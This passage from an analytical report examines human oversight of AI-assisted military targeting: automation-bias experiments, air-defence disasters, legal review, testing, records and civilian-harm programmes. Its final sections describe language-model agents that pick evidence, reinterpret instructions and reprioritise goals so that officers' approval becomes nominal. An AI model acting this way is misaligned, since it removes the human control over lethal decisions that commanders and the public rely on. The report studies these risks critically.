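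The second experiment used 423 American adults online and three virtual robots: a talking humanoid, a talking machine, and a machine that showed its verdicts only as text. When a robot disagreed with participants, they reversed 67.3 per cent of their identifications, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. The text-only machine was nearly as persuasive as the others. Participants reversed 65.1 per cent of their answers when it disagreed, compared with 67.9 per cent for the humanoid and 68.9 per cent for the talking machine.

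Participants deferred most when they were unsure. In the first experiment, those who deferred had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who did not. In the second, participants rated the robots' skill at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. It is reasonable to defer to an adviser you believe is more skilled, so the participants' mistake was mainly in believing that the robots were.

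The participants had little chance to correct that belief, because nobody told them which answers were right. Their only clue was how often the robot disagreed with them. A hypothetical adviser who was right 90 per cent of the time would disagree with a person who was right 72 per cent of the time in about four trials out of 12. The robot disagreed in six, and few people would notice the difference between four and six.

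Participants were less willing to reverse an answer of "civilian" than an answer of "enemy". Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may resist bad advice to do harm more than bad advice to hold back. This is mildly reassuring, but the participants had formed their own view before they heard the robot's advice, whereas an officer who receives a nominated target learns the machine's recommendation first.

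Holbrook and colleagues say that their task was not meant to model real target identification and bears no resemblance to military procedures. The participants were not soldiers and could not ask for another image or call an analyst. The reversal rates therefore show how strongly people can defer to a machine when they are unsure and have no other source to consult, but they do not predict how often an officer would approve a wrong target.

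### Cadets identifying aircraft

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries, who had taken the same test in 2022.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They practised five times with feedback, then completed ten rounds with time limits of seven or ten seconds. In the five easier rounds, the image showed enough to work out the right answer. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could keep or change their first answer. The researchers described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random.

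| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer (main analysis) | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed their answer (descriptive statistics) | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds where the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected right AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

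The first two rows appear to measure the same thing, but the paper does not explain why the rates in its main analysis are about half those in its descriptive statistics, which cover every round with advice. By either measure, cadets changed their answers roughly 40 per cent less often than civilians, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than either rate alone.

The rates of following wrong advice differ because the 3.9 and 9.0 per cent seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right and nobody could have made this mistake. Kahn and colleagues estimated the other figures, 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, from the rounds where the AI was wrong, after adjusting for differences between the participants. These are more useful to an officer's superiors.

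The last row shows both groups rejecting good advice 44 to 45 per cent of the time, which probably overstates their aversion to it. Kahn and colleagues define rejection as not switching to the right answer. Their totals are close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, so the rejections probably include many people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. They note that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer. Their experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

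Cadets changed more of their answers when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 per cent) than when it was described as still undergoing testing (4.6 per cent). Civilians changed 11.7 and 11.4 per cent respectively, which was not a significant difference. Neither group's responses differed significantly between AI and human advisers.

Kahn and colleagues think that military education may explain the cadets' better results, but they do not claim to have proved it. The two groups also differed in nationality, year of testing and skill at the task. In practice, cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly. Civilians identified 52 per cent, barely better than guessing, which gave them good reason to take advice.

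The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and knowledge of AI. None of those factors significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice, so the results don't particularly support courses on AI. The cadets were volunteers taking a short survey, and most had never held a post that involved approving attacks.

### Why the two studies differ

The gap between the studies comes partly from how the researchers counted. The 58.3 per cent is a share of the cases in which the robot disagreed, whereas the switching rates in the aircraft study include rounds in which the adviser agreed. Over all trials, participants changed about 30 per cent of their answers in the first robot experiment and about 35 per cent in the second. The closest equivalents in the aircraft study are the rates in its descriptive statistics, 23 per cent for civilians and 14 per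 cent for cadets. These rates are much closer together than the headline figures, but the gap is wider if the lower rates in the aircraft study's main analysis are correct.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the rest, because wrong advice is easier to resist when people can check it. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could compare the wings and tail with a guide, and they had practised with feedback. In the robot experiments, they had to rely on their memory of a briefly shown symbol, and the talking robots kept commenting on their choices.

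Recognising a tank in a clear image is more like the aircraft task, whereas judging from phone records whether a man belongs to an armed group is more like the robot task. The cadets' results therefore give little reason to trust officers to correct a system that ranks people.

### The Patriot in 2003 and the *Vincennes* in 1988

Two air defence disasters show what can happen when weapons are involved. The systems in both cases ran on rules rather than learned models, but their crews faced the same problem of deciding how far to trust the information on their screens.

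During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the other as a ballistic missile. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries also received little information from other radars, so a crew could be working largely on its own.

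The board also criticised the Patriot's largely automatic operating procedure and the army's training of operators to trust the software. This approach made sense for a heavy missile attack, in which nobody would have time to examine each target. But in 30 days the Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile (a hypothetical rate), it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones.

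The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly-fire incidents at 18 per cent of Patriot engagements, which matches two out of 11. According to an army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), battery control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills in tracking other aircraft had deteriorated. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control. It cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes, and it did not claim that operator trust alone caused the deaths. It also judged Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success, so the crews had good reason to trust the software for the task it was designed for.

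On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The official record does not support Kahn and colleagues' account of the case as algorithm aversion, in which the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected this. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) that Aegis had never been advertised as able to identify a type of aircraft, a judgement that belonged to the crew.

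Aegis supplied accurate measurements, but the crew misread them. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe first told the public that the plane was diving outside its air corridor. The inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty found that it was climbing inside the corridor. The crew had also misinterpreted the data on its speed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*.

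The same crew relied too much on another instrument. An operator picked up an identification signal that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced an F-14. The airliner was not sending that signal. It may have come from another aircraft at the airport the airliner had left, because the range setting on the operator's equipment did not follow a moving target automatically. One officer suggested that the plane might be commercial, but nobody else in the control room questioned the F-14 label. The captain was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and had less than five minutes to decide.

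Crowe doubted that a correct altitude reading would have changed the captain's decision, but he still recommended that the large display show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, promised modified displays and psychological tests for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

Operators need to know which readings to doubt and when. An order to trust machines less might have saved the aircraft over Iraq. On the *Vincennes*, the same order might have made the crew doubt the false F-14 signal, but it would also have given them another reason to disregard the correct altitude reading.

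### What an approver adds to a poor list

In the invented list of 1,800 combatants and 4,900 civilians, 27 per cent of the entries are right. Suppose an approver reviews every entry, rejects 30 per cent of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 5 per cent of the right ones. That leaves 1,710 combatants and 3,430 civilians, so 33 per cent of the approved entries are right. The effect of any approver follows from

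odds after review = odds before review × (share of right entries kept / share of wrong entries kept).

Here the odds rise only from 0.37 to 0.50, because they are multiplied by 0.95 / 0.70, or 1.36. The table shows what happens if the approver catches more of the wrong entries and still rejects 5 per cent of the right ones. All the rates are invented.

| Wrong entries rejected | Combatants approved | Civilians approved | Share of approvals that are right |
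|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,710 | 3,430 | 33% |
| 60% | 1,710 | 1,960 | 47% |
| 90% | 1,710 | 490 | 78% |
| 96% | 1,710 | 196 | 90% |

Even an approver who catches nine in ten of the wrong entries on a list this poor would be wrong in more than one approval in five. Human approval cannot make such a list reliable unless the approver has much better evidence than the system had.

Improving the system helps, but it may also make the approver less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a poor system gets 730 of 1,000 proposals wrong and a watchful approver catches 60 per cent of them, so 292 pass. A better system gets 50 wrong and a complacent approver catches 10 per cent, so 45 pass. The better system is far safer in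 this example, but its approver catches only five errors and would probably not notice if the system started to fail.

### How many minutes each proposal gets

Ten officers on 12-hour shifts have 7,200 working minutes a day between them. If they receive 1,000 proposals, they have 7.2 minutes for each. If they receive 5,000, they have 86 seconds. Neither figure allows for meals, handovers or waiting for an analyst to reply. The average interval between strikes on the first day of the war with Iran was also 86 seconds, but this is a coincidence.

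A force can also start from how long a proper review takes:

officers needed = proposals per day × minutes per review / 720.

If each review took 20 minutes (an invented figure) and each officer reviewed proposals for 12 hours a day, it would take 28 officers to review 1,000 proposals a day and 139 to review 5,000. Ten officers could review 360 a day. At the 20 seconds per review reported from Gaza, the same ten could approve 21,600 a day.

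The legal need for time is a need for time to gather information, so more time alone is not enough. In the robot experiments, participants could look at the final photograph for as long as they liked, but most still deferred to the robot when it disagreed, because the photograph no longer showed the answer. An officer with 20 minutes and no second source of evidence may approve the same targets, only more slowly.

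### Remedies for over-reliance

**Training** has the most direct evidence from a military setting, though that evidence is only the difference between cadets and civilians. The content of the training matters as much as the amount, since the Patriot crews had been trained to trust their software. A little training may also be worse than none, because Kahn and colleagues report that an earlier study of 9,000 adults found overconfidence among beginners with slight knowledge of AI, a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect. Officers probably benefit more from practice on realistic files, with feedback on which of the system's proposals were wrong, than from a lecture on how models work.

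Officers could also judge a file before seeing the machine's advice. Holbrook and colleagues recommend testing this, as well as giving advice only on request. They cite work by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced over-reliance in a task about planning healthy meals. But participants in both the robot and the aircraft studies gave their own answer first, and many in the robot study still abandoned it. Judging first does at least provide a record of when the advice changed an officer's mind. It is hard to arrange with a ranking system, because officers who receive a file already know that the system recommends the target.

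The method suits numerical estimates better. Love and colleagues asked 89 people to estimate the proportions of two colours on a screen, showed them a machine's estimate and let them revise their own. They calculated how much weight each person gave the advice:

weight of advice = (second answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

Earlier studies typically found that people gave advice an average weight of about 0.3. The most common strategy in this experiment was a simple average of the two estimates. If an officer expects ten civilian deaths and the software predicts two, a weight of 0.3 moves her estimate to 7.6. Averaging works well when both estimates contain random errors. It works badly if she knows that eight people are sheltering in the basement and the software lacks that information, because the correct response is then to ask why the estimates differ.

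**Showing uncertainty** had little effect in its simplest form. The robots told participants that their advice could be wrong and still persuaded them. The cadets did respond to being told that an adviser was "extensively tested", but that adviser was no more accurate than the other, so the description led them to follow bad advice as well as good. A trained officer may therefore be more vulnerable than an untrained one to a supplier's exaggerated test results. A force that shows officers a confidence figure should first check that the figure is calibrated for the conditions they work in.

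Explaining a machine's recommendation does not always help people judge it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs make users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A paragraph on why a building scored 0.92 might therefore help less than a link to the latest satellite image, which could show that the score is wrong.

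Neither experiment included a second reviewer, but the possible benefit can be calculated. If a second reviewer with the same error rates independently checks the 5,140 entries that the first approved, 40 per cent of the entries both approve are right, up from 33 per cent after the first review. The share stays at 33 per cent if the second reviewer sees the first approval and endorses everything. On the *Vincennes*, three other crew members supported the false report that the airliner was descending, and the inquiry could not tell whether they had reached that conclusion independently. A second reviewer should therefore see the evidence before learning the first reviewer's verdict, and preferably have a different source to consult.

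**Planted false proposals** could measure how often officers reject wrong targets, which the other remedies aim to improve. Airport security software already inserts images of fictional weapons to test the people who screen bags. If an officer rejects 15 of 50 planted proposals, the force can estimate that she rejects 30 per cent of wrong targets, with a margin of about 19 to 44 per cent. Planted proposals might also keep officers alert when the system is usually right, in line with the finding by Lyell and Coiera, although the experiments on targeting did not test this. The force must also count how many sound proposals she rejects, since an officer who rejected everything would score 100 per cent. Because some officers will approve planted proposals, the authorisation gate must be unable to release a weapon against any target in a planted proposal.

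## Testing, legal review and records

Planting wrong targets among a system's proposals measures how often officers catch them, but only once the system is in use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires an earlier check on the system itself. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

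### Legal review under Article 36

Each state carries out its own reviews, usually through defence ministry lawyers working with engineers and military staff. The Protocol prescribes no procedure and does not oblige a state to publish the result, so outsiders often cannot tell how thorough a review was, or whether it took place. According to an article in *JUSTICE*, the United States reviews its weapons without being a party to the Protocol, but Israel does not. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) examines whether customary law requires such reviews.

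The reviewers ask whether any treaty bans the weapon, and whether a force could use it as intended and still obey general rules such as distinction. They don't have to consider every possible misuse, so the result depends heavily on how the intended use is defined. The Los Angeles Times cites two people familiar with Palantir's contracts, who said it is not unusual for staff to understand tools such as Maven differently from how the contract describes them. A reviewer who read only the contract would not learn that some staff expected the software to flag old intelligence. The most useful result of a review is a list of conditions, such as that the force may use the system for vehicles but not for people, and only in clear weather.

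It is unclear whether Article 36 covers decision support systems. The Protocol does not define "weapon", "means" or "method of warfare", and the Asser Institute's *New publication on Article 36 and AI Decision-Support Systems* describes the legal position of software without a weapon attached as unsettled. According to a post on the ICRC's blog (2022), such software is easy to overlook because the debate concentrates on machines that attack by themselves.

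Legal review should cover decision-support software if a change in its output could change whom the force attacks. By that test, Lavender, Gospel and Maven need review, while a tool for planning fuel deliveries does not. Some may object that software which only informs people resembles a map, which no state reviews as a weapon, but a map does not nominate anyone for attack. A state could in good faith read the law differently. Its commanders would still have to verify targets under Article 57, and without a review they would lack much of the information they need about the system's limits.

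The treaty also has no rule for when a change makes a reviewed system count as new. Retraining can change every candidate's score, and a new data source can add people the system has never scored. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, so if every new source required a full legal review, staff would probably ignore the requirement.

A more workable arrangement is for engineers to repeat the tests after every change and return the system to the lawyers if the results fall outside the limits set in the original review. They would also return it if the force wanted to use it in a new region, for a new type of target or with a lower threshold. A system that keeps learning in service soon differs from the version the lawyers reviewed, so engineers would have to freeze the model between reviews.

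### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a detector of protected sites goes through 3,000 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰.

A detector that fails in 0.1 per cent of cases has a 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, and a detector that fails more often has a smaller chance. Passing the test therefore supports a failure rate below about 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. As a rough rule, the limit is 3 divided by the number of trials completed without a failure, so supporting a limit of 0.01 per cent takes 30,000 trials. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the limit to 0.16 per cent.

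Even a 0.1 per cent failure rate may be too high, because a detector that checked 1,000 protected sites a day would miss one a day on average.

A test scene helps measure the detector's miss rate only if it contains a protected site. If only 60 of the 3,000 test scenes contain one, the other 2,940 can reveal false alarms but not misses. If the detector finds the site in all 60, the test supports a claim that the miss rate is below about 5 per cent. At a 5 per cent miss rate, the shield in the earlier example let through two of 40 dangerous proposals. The trials must also be independent. If the 3,000 scenes are video frames from 30 flights, a detector that recognises a clinic in one frame will probably recognise it in the next. The test is then closer to 30 trials, which, even with no misses, support only a claim that the rate is below about 10 per cent.

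The limit applies only to conditions like those in the test. If 150 of the 3,000 trials took place in dust, all involving protected sites, the limit for dusty days is about 2 per cent, 20 times weaker than the overall figure. If the hospitals in a new theatre look unlike any in the test, the test supports no limit for them. Maven's first major use was in Ukraine, where it gave mixed results. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), snow, dense foliage and decoys hinder it, as do deserts such as western Iraq, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly. An average taken over one of these theatres would be a poor guide to Maven's performance in the other.

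A new model also needs a new test, because it can fail on cases the old one handled correctly. Repeating the same 3,000 trials is a sensible start, but engineers can rely on them too much. Suppose they try 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent, and keep any that passes all 3,000 trials without a failure. If the versions fail independently, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes by luck. The final test should therefore use cases the engineers have never seen.

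### Testing the score, the predicates, the shield and the officer

The ranking, the predicates, the shield and the human approval each need a separate test, because a single accuracy figure for the whole system would not show which part is failing.

| Question | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does a score of 0.9 mean 90 per cent? | Establish the truth about a sample of candidates from a source that the model did not use | An estimate for that population |
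| How often do the predicates miss a protected object? | Compare the system's data with an independent survey of sites | An estimate for that area and date |
| Does the shield obey its specification? | Examine every case that the specification covers | A proof |
| Does the officer catch wrong proposals? | Plant false proposals in her ordinary work | An estimate for that officer and workload |

Checking calibration takes a large sample. If 90 of 100 candidates with a score of 0.9 turn out to be correctly identified, the true share could lie between about 83 and 94 per cent. Finding out whether each candidate was correctly identified can be harder than the statistics, since establishing what one man does for an armed group could take months.

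To test the predicates, a force could use a list of schools from an aid organisation that did not help build the military database. If the system recognised 380 of 400 schools in a hypothetical test, its estimated miss rate would be 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 8 per cent.

Engineers can test the shield exhaustively because everything the test needs is inside the software. A shield that combines 12 yes-or-no predicates can receive 4,096 combinations of answers, and a computer can check every one. For rules about sequences of events, formal methods can cover every sequence that the formal model allows. The proof is only as good as the model and the predicates, and it applies only to the exact program examined, so engineers must repeat it after any change. They cannot prove in this way that the score, the predicates or the officer's decisions are correct,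 because that depends on buildings and people outside the software.

Planted proposals have to resemble the mistakes the system makes. An officer who rejects a tank labelled as an ambulance might still miss a school with an outdated military label and an otherwise plausible file. Anna Mysyshyn, a researcher on AI governance, told the congressional hearing covered by Military Times that tests should include realistic time pressure and check whether operators can interrupt the system.

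A system can perform poorly even if each part tests well. Suppose the detector misses 5 per cent of protected sites and the officer independently misses 40 per cent of those that reach her. Then 2 per cent of protected sites get past both, but more will if she relies on the same database as the detector. A force should therefore also test the whole process by planting errors in a copy of the database and counting how many reach final approval.

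Testing also has to continue after deployment, because conditions change. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Pentagon's own guidelines call for this monitoring, although some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to represent the 378 uses of AI the Pentagon had reported by February 2026.

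Military Times reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) that the Pentagon division meant to promote rigorous testing and monitoring had filled three of its ten posts by February, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. In a separate review, the GAO found that test policies across the department did not fully follow leading practices such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly.

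### What a record must hold

No test will predict every failure, so investigators must be able to reconstruct a particular decision. The table shows a record for the invented lorry example, in which approval lapsed when a minibus arrived.

| Item | Entry | What it lets an investigator check |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Image of 10:12; no-strike list of 3 March | Whether the information was out of date |
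| Model | Version 7, threshold 0.8 | Whether this version had passed its tests |
| Score | 0.85, second of 60 | Why the lorry reached an officer |
| Constraints | Area and listed sites passed; proportionality not assessed | What the shield left to the officer |
| Display | A copy of the screen at 10:20 | What the officer could have known |
| Time | Opened 10:05, approved 10:20 | Whether she had time to examine the file |
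| Reasons | "Soldiers loading ammunition, no civilians nearby" | Whether her judgement was reasonable |
| Outcome | Cancelled at 10:28, minibus beside the lorry | Whether the second check worked |

The reasons need to be specific enough that someone could show them to be false. A ticked box marked "verified" gives an investigator nothing to test, but anyone can check the 10:12 image to see whether soldiers were loading ammunition.

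The force must also keep a copy of the model, because engineers cannot rerun it from a version number alone. A rerun may still not explain the score. Chapa, the scholar of military ethics, told the same hearing that it can be difficult to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation. A language model may also give a different answer when rerun, so the record must include its original output. Staff should be able to add entries to the record but not alter or delete them.

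A record of this kind shows only what reached the system. At Minab, it would not have contained the analyst's 2019 remarks about changes to the site, so investigators would also have needed other sources. Gathering other evidence takes many people. For an inquiry into a single strike in 2023, US Central Command assigned a general and a team of ten, who interviewed more than 40 witnesses and visited sites in three countries over about five months. No force could do that for each of 1,000 strikes carried out in one day, so for most of them the record made at the time will be the main evidence.

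### What refusal rates can show

If the records include refused proposals, a force can calculate how often its officers say no. The refusal rate depends on the share of proposals that are wrong (*w*), the share of those that the officer catches (*c*) and the share of sound proposals that she refuses by mistake (*f*):

refusal rate = *wc* + (1 − *w*)*f*.

One number cannot reveal three unknowns. In this invented example, two officers each receive 1,000 proposals and refuse 55.

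| | First officer | Second officer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals received | 50 | 500 |
| Wrong proposals refused | 45 | 50 |
| Sound proposals refused | 10 | 5 |
| Approvals | 945 | 945 |
| Approvals that are wrong | 5 (0.5%) | 450 (48%) |

A refusal rate of 5.5 per cent could therefore mean that reviewers are catching the few errors a good system makes, or that they are missing nearly all the errors of a very bad one.

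An officer's refusal rate becomes informative when the force has other evidence. If an independent check shows that 100 of 1,000 proposals are wrong and the officer refuses only five, she catches at most 5 per cent of the errors. Planted proposals also let the force estimate how many real proposals are wrong. Suppose an officer refuses 30 per cent of the wrong proposals and 5 per cent of the sound ones in such a test, and 10 per cent of all her real proposals. The share of real proposals that are wrong is then *w* = (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.30 − 0.05), or about 20 per cent. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

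A sudden change in the refusal rate is a good reason to investigate, though it could come from a new model, a new officer or a busier week. Commanders should not set a target rate, because an officer could meet it by refusing files at random.

### The inspector general's findings

To learn whether approvals were right, a force also has to find out whom its strikes killed. In 2022, after a series of studies of civilian deaths, the Pentagon adopted a plan for this with 11 objectives and 133 actions. The Defense Department's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) published its evaluation of the plan in May 2026.

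By February 2025 the department had issued policies, hired staff and opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The evaluation lists seven objectives as mostly complete by then and four as partly complete, although its appendix lists six and five. Senior officials then proposed to cut or abolish much of the programme. None of the 11 objectives was fully complete by the September 2025 deadline, though the Joint Staff, which coordinates the armed services, maintains that one was. By April 2026 the defence secretary had announced no decision on the proposals, but the steering committee had stopped meeting, many staff had left or moved to other work, and the Army had stopped funding the data platform.

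The platform would have stored reports of civilian harm in a standard form. The evaluation describes it as on track for first use in October 2025 but also reports that users who tested it found it unusable, so it might have been late even with funding. DoD OIG also found that the guidance for assessing civilian harm set no minimum standard, such as a list of questions that every assessment must answer. Without common questions, investigators can't easily compare incidents or look for a recurring fault in one model.

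DoD OIG also criticised the Joint Staff for not standardising how confident an officer must be in the intelligence before treating a target as positively identified. The Joint Staff replied that the plan had asked it only to standardise the terminology. The plan's wording supports that reply, but the same intelligence could still be enough for an attack in one command but not in another. DoD OIG's companion report, *Management Advisory*, deals with targeting terms, but its full text is classified.

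The Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, answered that the department was complying with the law because the centre still had full-time staff. A July article in The Intercept (2026) reported that the centre had shrunk from 40 people in early 2025 to nine. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, that the department was breaking the law. Driscoll attributed some of the disruption to reorganisation, according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). That same week, the American commander of the war with Iran said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, according to a May article in The Intercept (2026).

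### Whether AI took part in a particular strike

On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that month that computer vision had helped identify the targets. One strike, on a parked car in Iraq, killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing nearby. The military later acknowledged a civilian death and sent his family a letter of condolence.

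When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error, a Central Command spokesperson said that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. If the military could not know this, its investigators might have found no indication of AI even if it had played a part. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm, and none examined the technology used to choose the target.

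Some of the missing information may already exist. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs Project Maven, has used AI so routinely that it created a standard notice for intelligence products made with AI, according to its former director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth. If strike records kept those notices, investigators could at least tell which attacks relied on intelligence made with AI.

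The campaign group Article 36 wants international rules that would require states to disclose the AI functions they use in targeting and any resulting harm. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA made a narrower proposal to Congress, that the Pentagon's existing mandatory annual report on civilian casualties should state whether AI was involved.

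## Whether learned systems should be limited to advice

Klasing wants AI involvement in a strike to be reported, but such a report would not tell readers whether the software had suggested the target or chosen it. Armed forces, lawyers and philosophers disagree about which of these a learned system should be allowed to do. Some would confine it to advice, while others think advice can leave the officer with nothing to judge. Some would let a weapon choose targets within narrow limits, and others expect that wars with fast fighting and heavy jamming will require much wider delegation.

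### Advice without a trigger

Wei and Shu hold the strictest view on language models, that a model's output must never trigger force by itself. The president of the International Committee of the Red Cross put the principle more broadly in a 2025 statement, *Preserving human control over the use of force*, asking that "humans retain control of life and death decisions, whatever the context". The Pentagon describes its current practice in similar terms. In a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, an official said the department's AI does "not autonomously select or strike targets".

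Limiting learned systems to advice leaves the decision on every attack to a person who can ask questions, refuse, and be held responsible for the decision. An authorisation gate can enforce this limit.

The rule's drawback is that a force must give up any attack that nobody approves in time. Applied without exception, it would stop a ship's guns from firing automatically at an incoming missile. The ICRC does not go that far in its treaty proposals, which would ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest.

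### When the officer has little left to judge

Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that an advisory label is not enough for agents built on large language models. Such an agent receives a goal in plain language, plans the steps, uses tools such as databases and sensors, examines the results and repeats this until it assesses the goal as met. Her main concern is *data fusion*, which combines reports from many sources into one picture of the battlefield. Lattice, a command platform from the American company Anduril, does this, but she finds no public evidence that it uses such agents.

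She identifies four features that make these agents attractive for data fusion and argues that each transfers decisions from people to software.

An agent has initiative. It decides whether it has enough evidence, directs another sensor if it does not, and decides when to consult a human. Older software asks for human input at points its designers fixed in advance. An agent might use a record that shade had once altered a vehicle's colour, and accept a lower level of confidence without consulting anyone. Programmers can specify when it must ask, but if a language model interprets that instruction, the model in effect decides what the instruction requires.

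The agent also interprets conflicting information. Drone footage may show four vehicles while a patrol reports "a small convoy" and an intercepted fuel request suggests a different number. Older software might display the reading with the highest confidence, whereas the agent infers what the discrepancy means. Its output is partly random and its workings are opaque, so an officer may be unable to find out why it made that inference.

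*Goal direction* means that the agent divides a commander's order into smaller goals and changes their priority as events develop, so it pursues its own version of the order. Its *dynamic memory* affects how it interprets new reports, so it may treat two situations differently even though they look identical to an observer. The observer cannot tell whether the agent used relevant earlier information or made a mistake.

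Davidovic holds that human judgement must at least be a key part of the ordinary explanation of why an attack happened, but she does not demand a human decision at every step. She argues that if an agent chose the evidence that led a force to strike one building and not another, most of the explanation lies in what the agent kept and discarded.

She considers three objections. One is that people exercise judgement when they design and test the agent. She agrees that judgement can come this early, but she thinks that when an agent rewrites its own goals and plans, the result is too far removed from what its designers intended.

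Critics might also propose that people supervise the agent while it works. Davidovic accepts that real supervision would satisfy some advocates of human control, but she doubts that it is possible, because no person can follow so many decisions in real time. Another AI system would have to do the supervising, and the people watching that system would judge whether it worked properly, not whether a target was lawful.

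Davidovic responds to a possible objection, that a military officer still makes the final decision, with the case of a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer withheld a video supporting the man's alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the withheld video explains the mistake. She argues that a military officer who reasons over evidence selected by an agent is in the same position.

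The comparison supports a narrower conclusion than hers. Courts deal with withheld evidence by requiring disclosure and giving the accused a lawyer who looks for it, and the prosecutor's decision still matters. Officers resemble the misled prosecutor only when everything they can consult has passed through the agent.

Suppose 100 proposals are wrong, and for each one a record exists that would reveal the mistake. An officer catches 90 per cent of the mistakes when the record is in her file and none when it is missing. If the agent leaves the record out of the file in 60 cases, she catches 36 mistakes, and even a perfect officer would catch only 40. If a search that uses no language model recovers the record in half of those 60 cases, the original officer has 70 of the records and catches 63 mistakes. In this invented example, adding the search catches 27 more mistakes, whereas a perfect officer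 without it would catch only 4 more.

Davidovic bases her claim that approval becomes "window dressing" on how agents work, and she gives no measurements of how often they discard decisive evidence. Even without such agents, decisive evidence can fail to reach officers, as it did at Minab, when the analyst's correction stayed in a separate system. But a force has no good answer to her argument if its officers have no other way to see the evidence.

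She considers a ban on agents in data fusion unrealistic, but she does not conclude that forces should drop the approval and let agents attack. She asks for new methods of testing, limits on how far human judgement may be from the outcome, and controls that no language model interprets. A shield or an authorisation gate written in ordinary code would be such a control, although it would restrict the attack, not the agent's choice of evidence. She also accepts that human involvement can reduce the risks of simpler software, such as object recognition that identifies targets.

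### Autonomy within narrow limits

A more permissive view allows a weapon to act without a person approving each target if people have restricted in advance what it can attack, where and for how long. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives", through which people would take moral and legal responsibility for a weapon before it operates. The paper points out that militaries have lawfully used software to control weapons for more than 40 years.

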